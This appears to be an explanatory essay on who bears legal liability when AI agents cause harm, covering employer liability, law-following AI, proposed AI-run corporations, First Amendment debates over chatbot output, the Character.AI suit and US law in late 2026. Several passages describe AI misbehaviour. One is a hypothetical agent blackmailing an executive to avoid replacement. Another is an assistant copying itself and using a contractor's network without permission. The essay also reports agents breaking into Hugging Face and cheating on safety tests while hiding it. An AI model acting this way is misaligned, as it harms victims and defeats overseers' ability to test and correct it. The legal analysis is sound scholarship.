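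The limits of employers' liability offer Salib better support. An employer is usually not liable when an employee acts purely for personal ends. Arbel and colleagues cite a 1995 California case in which a hospital was not liable for a sexual assault by an employee, because the assault was outside the scope of the job. An AI agent that blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced is not acting for the business that deployed it either. If courts applied the same rule to AI, that business could escape liability in the cases that worry Salib. The victim would then have to prove that a human had been careless, and could not sue the agent instead.

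More basically, an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits, but AI agents currently have no legal duties to breach. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff and lets them work without oversight. Holding the founder liable for what the agents do would be difficult, partly because the agents are not legal persons.

A legislature could remove both obstacles by making developers or deployers strictly liable for whatever their AI agents do. Salib and Goldstein welcome new laws that hold humans accountable, citing Weil's proposal as an example, but they say such laws will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. They refer readers to Kolt (2026) for the shortcomings of existing law; that article, *Governing AI Agents*, examines the law on people who act for others. Salib and Goldstein do not explain why strict liability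 would then fail rather than become less effective. Even if it no longer made developers more careful, it could still compensate victims as long as the developer had money.

### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues have proposed another way to govern AI agents directly, which they call law-following AI. Developers would design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users told them to. Agents currently have no legal duties, so the proposal would also give them some, as O'Keefe explains for LawAI, but without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that an agent could have legal duties without having any rights.

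The idea of law-following AI challenges Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI needs rights before the law can usefully regulate it. They reply in a footnote that law-following AI tries to make systems want to obey, while their proposal goes further by letting people sue an AI and take its money or restrict its freedom.

That difference is real, but it does not show that duties need rights. An agent trained to obey the law does not need to have anything to lose, provided the training works. *The Law-Following AI Framework* casts doubt on this by pointing out that developers cannot reduce the behaviour of deep learning systems to fixed rules, as they can with ordinary software. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems whose training has failed to give them the right goals. Their remedy could still work on such a system, but only if the system valued keeping its property more than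 what it could gain by breaking the law.

Legal duties for AI agents could be useful even if they did not change how the agents behave. If an agent had a duty not to damage other people's files, a court could treat a breach as the wrong for which the agent's user or developer must pay. This would remove one obstacle to employer-style liability without giving the agent any property. Salib and Goldstein's footnote does not consider this use of duties.

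### Could an AI's liability protect its developer?

If victims could sue AI systems, developers might argue that victims should sue the AI instead of the developer. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib thought that much of the liability should fall on an AI that had rights. Liability should give an incentive to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and by then the developer would have little control over the system. But a developer that had trained the system negligently could still be liable, and a court could hold the developer and the AI each responsible for the full amount.

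Salib's answer prevents developers from escaping liability altogether, but a victim could collect only what the AI owned if the developer had been careful or the victim could not prove otherwise. Strict liability for the developer would close this gap. Salib also objects to placing all the liability on developers because they would have so little control over the AI. His own proposal would cause part of this problem by legally barring developers from interfering with an AI that had rights.

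A newly released AI might own almost nothing. Salib pointed out that the law need not let it escape its debts through bankruptcy and could make it pay victims out of its future earnings. He expects AI labour as a whole to become extremely valuable, but he acknowledged that some systems might earn little. A victim with a claim against a model that newer ones had overtaken might therefore recover little. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested making each AI buy insurance from its developer, to give the developer a reason to make it safe. Salib worried that a developer with no competitors could charge the AI far too much. But if the AI could buy insurance elsewhere, the developer would have less reason to make it safe. Salib said he had not thought the problem through.

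A court would also have to work out which AI to hold liable. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then, some of the AI systems involved no longer exist. Fining the wrong system would not deter the one responsible.

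Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for this purpose, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name and act only through a secure digital certificate. A victim could therefore sue the company without finding out which copy of which model had done the damage. The AI systems would need the company's resources to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid costly lawsuits and to keep out other systems that might waste its money. The human owners could still be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. This standard is close to negligence, so if the owners had been careful, the victim might again be able to recover only what the A-corp owned.

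In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a version of the idea, a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

Shruti Rajagopalan disputes the comparison with corporations that all these proposals make. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners but no human managers. Fines and prosecutions deter ordinary companies partly because their managers fear losing their jobs or going to prison. In an A-corp,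 deterrence would depend much more on whether the AI systems in charge acted to protect the company's money.

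## How liability depends on free speech law and public oversight

Anyone who sues a developer over what its chatbot wrote has to deal with the First Amendment, which protects speech from the US government. The amendment applies even though the developer is a private company and no official has censored anything, because the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a state restricts speech when its courts award damages for it.

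If a chatbot's text is protected speech, many claims become much harder to win. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes a leading precedent in which two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher, holding that products liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE, thinks courts should treat most chatbot answers the same way.

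This defence is less of a threat to the company whose files were corrupted. Tone counts a break-in by an AI agent among the tangible harms that ordinary tort law is meant to address.

### Who speaks when a model writes

In his 2024 law review article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that no one with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model generates text. He contrasts AI models with the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border guard in a totalitarian state. The game's designer built it to convey a message. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of an insect called the western corn rootworm, but OpenAI had no message about the insect. Developers want a model that can say almost anything, including things they have never thought about or would disagree with. Even a developer with a message would struggle to make a model convey it reliably,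 because the model learns its own rules for producing text during training.

Salib thinks users are not speaking either. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants an answer they could not have given themselves, and the answer is no more their speech than a human expert's reply would be. The model has no constitutional rights of its own. A corporation can assert only the speech rights of the people who make it up, and none of them is speaking.

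Salib concludes that the government still faces some limits when it restricts this text. People have an interest in hearing what a model produces, as they do in hearing foreigners who have no First Amendment rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. A legitimate reason was enough to outweigh the academics' interest in listening. People also use models as tools for their own writing, and a law restricting such tools must serve a substantial government interest and fit it reasonably well. Both tests are much easier to pass than the one for laws that restrict protected speech because of its content.

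Salib was mainly concerned with safety regulation, not lawsuits. He wanted legislators to be able to penalise a model for producing instructions for making tear gas, for instance, because users might trick the same model into producing instructions for a nerve agent. He also stated his views on tort law unusually clearly, writing that it can efficiently deter small or moderate harms but not catastrophes such as pandemics, because the developer would be unable to pay the damages. This puts him close to van der Merwe and colleagues in the 2024 exchange, although he cited Weil's proposal as a contrary view. He suggested that a developer might pay for each mildly dangerous output, while the law could keep a highly dangerous model off the market.

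Eugene Volokh (2024), a First Amendment scholar, responded to Salib by name in the Lawfare article *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*. He thinks developers do shape what their models say, by choosing training data and correcting the results, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's direction without writing the articles. This fairly describes how developers make a model polite or cautious. It is less convincing for the rootworm example, because OpenAI presumably had no editorial policy on rootworms.

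Volokh puts more weight on the rights of users, who read what models write and use it in their own writing. His argument about readers does not require a human speaker. Aristotle has no constitutional rights, but a ban on his books would still violate the rights of people who want to read them. Volokh's example is a state that restricts what AI may write about abortion or climate change. Salib himself is unsure that the government could single out a political viewpoint in this way.

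Salib and Volokh therefore disagree less about who is speaking than about how much protection a listener gets when the speaker has none. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the hardest precedent for Salib. The Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the recipient asked for it. Salib says in a footnote that the case was really about forcing dissidents to reveal themselves. That is a possible reading, but the decision also supports Volokh's view that listeners' rights alone can invalidate a law.

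The disagreement would matter in a defamation case. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a senator took bribes. Volokh would let the senator sue. He thinks the company could not defend itself by pointing to a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. He also thinks Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what others post, does not cover text that a company's own model composed. But the senator would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Volokh thinks this might be possible if the senator had reported the error and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from repeating it.

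In Salib's view, the Constitution would not require this proof, because the requirement exists to avoid discouraging protected speakers. He makes the point about safety regulations, but it should apply equally to lawsuits. The senator's state could then make the company pay for even the first false answer.

Volokh is less certain about physical injury. He thinks a company might be liable for dangerous medical advice if it knew about the specific error and took no reasonable steps to stop it. He considers it an open question whether the Constitution protects accurate information that helps someone commit a crime.

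In the Lawfare article *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, Branum (2026) raised a more practical objection to Salib and others who deny that AI output is protected speech. If the Constitution protects what people write but not what models write, someone has to tell the two apart. Branum imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate and leaves it posting for weeks. AI-text detectors are unreliable, and even a perfect one could not show whether a person had adopted the words as their own. Branum expects institutions to check instead whether a real person controls each account, which would make it harder to write anonymously.

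This problem is serious for rules that cover everything people post online, but much smaller for suits against developers. When a family sues over a chatbot's conversations with their child, nobody disputes that the model wrote the chatbot's replies. Branum accepts that courts may be able to determine authorship in an individual lawsuit, where they can examine the prompts and any later editing.

### The Character.AI case

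One of the first rulings on whether a chatbot's text is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds. Conway let most of it continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

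According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge found that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did not decide that the output was not speech, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it. Her ruling left open how much protection that right provides, which is where Salib and Volokh differ most.

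Conway allowed the products liability claims over defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed the negligence claim, because she found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had helped build the underlying model. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress through outrageous conduct.

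Goldman, a law professor, thinks nobody can separate the app from its ideas, because describing what is wrong with the app means describing its content. Courts have sometimes agreed. Tone cites a suit against Netflix by the family of a girl who took her own life after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. The family blamed Netflix's recommendation algorithm, but the court wrote, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

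The free speech objection is strong when the alleged defect is that a character seemed loving or claimed to be real. It is weaker when the alleged defect is a missing age check, which a company could add without changing what the characters say. Goldman argues that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring such checks. But Branum notes that the Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law requiring them for sexual material that minors have no right to see, so any such prohibition is not absolute.

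No higher court reviewed Conway's decision, and it does not bind other courts. She refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025 (McWaters and Stubblefield 2026). The case settled in January 2026, so no one will learn whether she would have changed her mind after hearing the evidence.

### Overseeing the companies that build AI agents

In Frazier and colleagues' September 2026 podcast about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Salib said that OpenAI had learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, and that AI companies had no duty to disclose such events. He called for much stronger reporting requirements and much more money for investigators, who might work for the government or for competing private organisations. He also found it plausible that outsiders should continuously monitor AI companies as they train and deploy models, with or without the companies' consent.

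The investigation of the OpenAI incident shows why Salib wanted more than voluntary cooperation. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated without pay. OpenAI gave them two days, then extended this to six. The investigation did not cover the company's culture and staffing, or a later episode in which agents may have compromised OpenAI's own systems. The investigators needed about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They read the records using OpenAI's models, including one that Salib believed had taken part in the break-in.

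Salib doubted that even compulsory oversight would be enough. He thought capable people at OpenAI and Anthropic had sincerely tried to contain their agents and failed. Most product safety rules are designed for products that do not work against their testers. Investigating plane crashes makes flying safer, but the agents, unlike planes, tried to cheat on their safety tests and looked for ways to hide it.

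Although Salib did not make the point, the oversight he proposed would probably make negligence claims easier to win. The company with the corrupted files usually cannot demand the developer's records until its case survives a motion to dismiss, and in federal court it must allege specific facts to survive one. A public incident report could supply those facts. Reports of earlier escapes could also show that the developer had been warned, making it hard to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will protect themselves by not investigating, and a duty to report would give them less opportunity to do so.

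The effect of the reports on liability would depend largely on whether victims could use them in court. Salib compared AI oversight to air crash investigations, but Congress bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports in suits for damages. They can use its investigators' factual reports. A legislature that wanted AI companies to be candid might choose a similar compromise.

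Safety rules can also help define reasonable care. In the August 2026 Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still forming. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred.

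Suppose a statute required developers to cut off an agent's network access during certain tests, and one developer did not. The company with the corrupted files would no longer have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have cut off access, but it would still have to prove that the lapse caused the damage. Obeying the statute would strengthen a developer's defence but usually would not guarantee success.

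A California law, for example, requires chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A family suing an operator without one could cite the law as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

Salib's doubt about oversight also applies to negligence. If an AI agent deceives a developer that ran every required test, a court may find that the developer took reasonable care. The victim would then recover nothing from the developer unless strict liability applied.

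### US law in late 2026

Federal law has changed little so far. Axios described the Take It Down Act as the main federal statute on AI by August 2026. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. It does not address who must pay when an AI agent damages a stranger's files.

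The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, is the bill closest to the subject. According to Bloomberg Government, it would apply products liability to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers. It could settle whether an AI system is a product, but no statute can remove a constitutional defence. Congress has also been divided over whether technology companies owe their users a duty of care. Axios reported that a Senate bill would require reasonable care in designing features that increase children's use of a platform, while the KIDS Act, which the House passed, left that language out.

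A December 2025 proposal would repeal Section 230. If Volokh is right that the section does not cover the output of a company's own model, repeal would change little for chatbot developers. But Branum notes that no court has yet decided the question.

Tort law is mostly state law, so Congress could also limit developers' liability by overriding state law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Goldman thought the moratorium's effect on suits like Garcia's would depend on the final wording. A ban on laws about AI would not necessarily affect negligence or products liability, which apply to every industry. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's tort law.

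Some states require AI companies to report serious incidents. Frazier, crediting Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, said these laws probably miss events like the OpenAI break-in, because they usually apply only when financial losses exceed a certain amount or lives are in danger. California's SB 53, for example, covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. A loss of control that only corrupted files would not meet that definition, even if the same failure could have done far more damage.

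Victims might also sue under federal hacking law, but a court would have to decide who did the hacking. Techdirt, a technology blog, reported in August 2026 that a federal appeals court had held that a person, not an AI agent, accesses a computer under the statute. In a case like the one about the corrupted files, a court would still have to decide whether that person worked for the developer or the customer.

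The number of lawsuits is growing. Tone cites a tracker that listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in August 2026. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision was about overlap with state court cases, so it is not evidence of how judges will treat the free speech defence.

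Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states filed separately but shared lawyers, that their complaints contain long identical passages, and that many of their accusations resemble those Meta settled in August. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. Those documents could help show how carefully OpenAI ran its tests.

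Litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University may test both foreseeability and free speech. One woman's suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.
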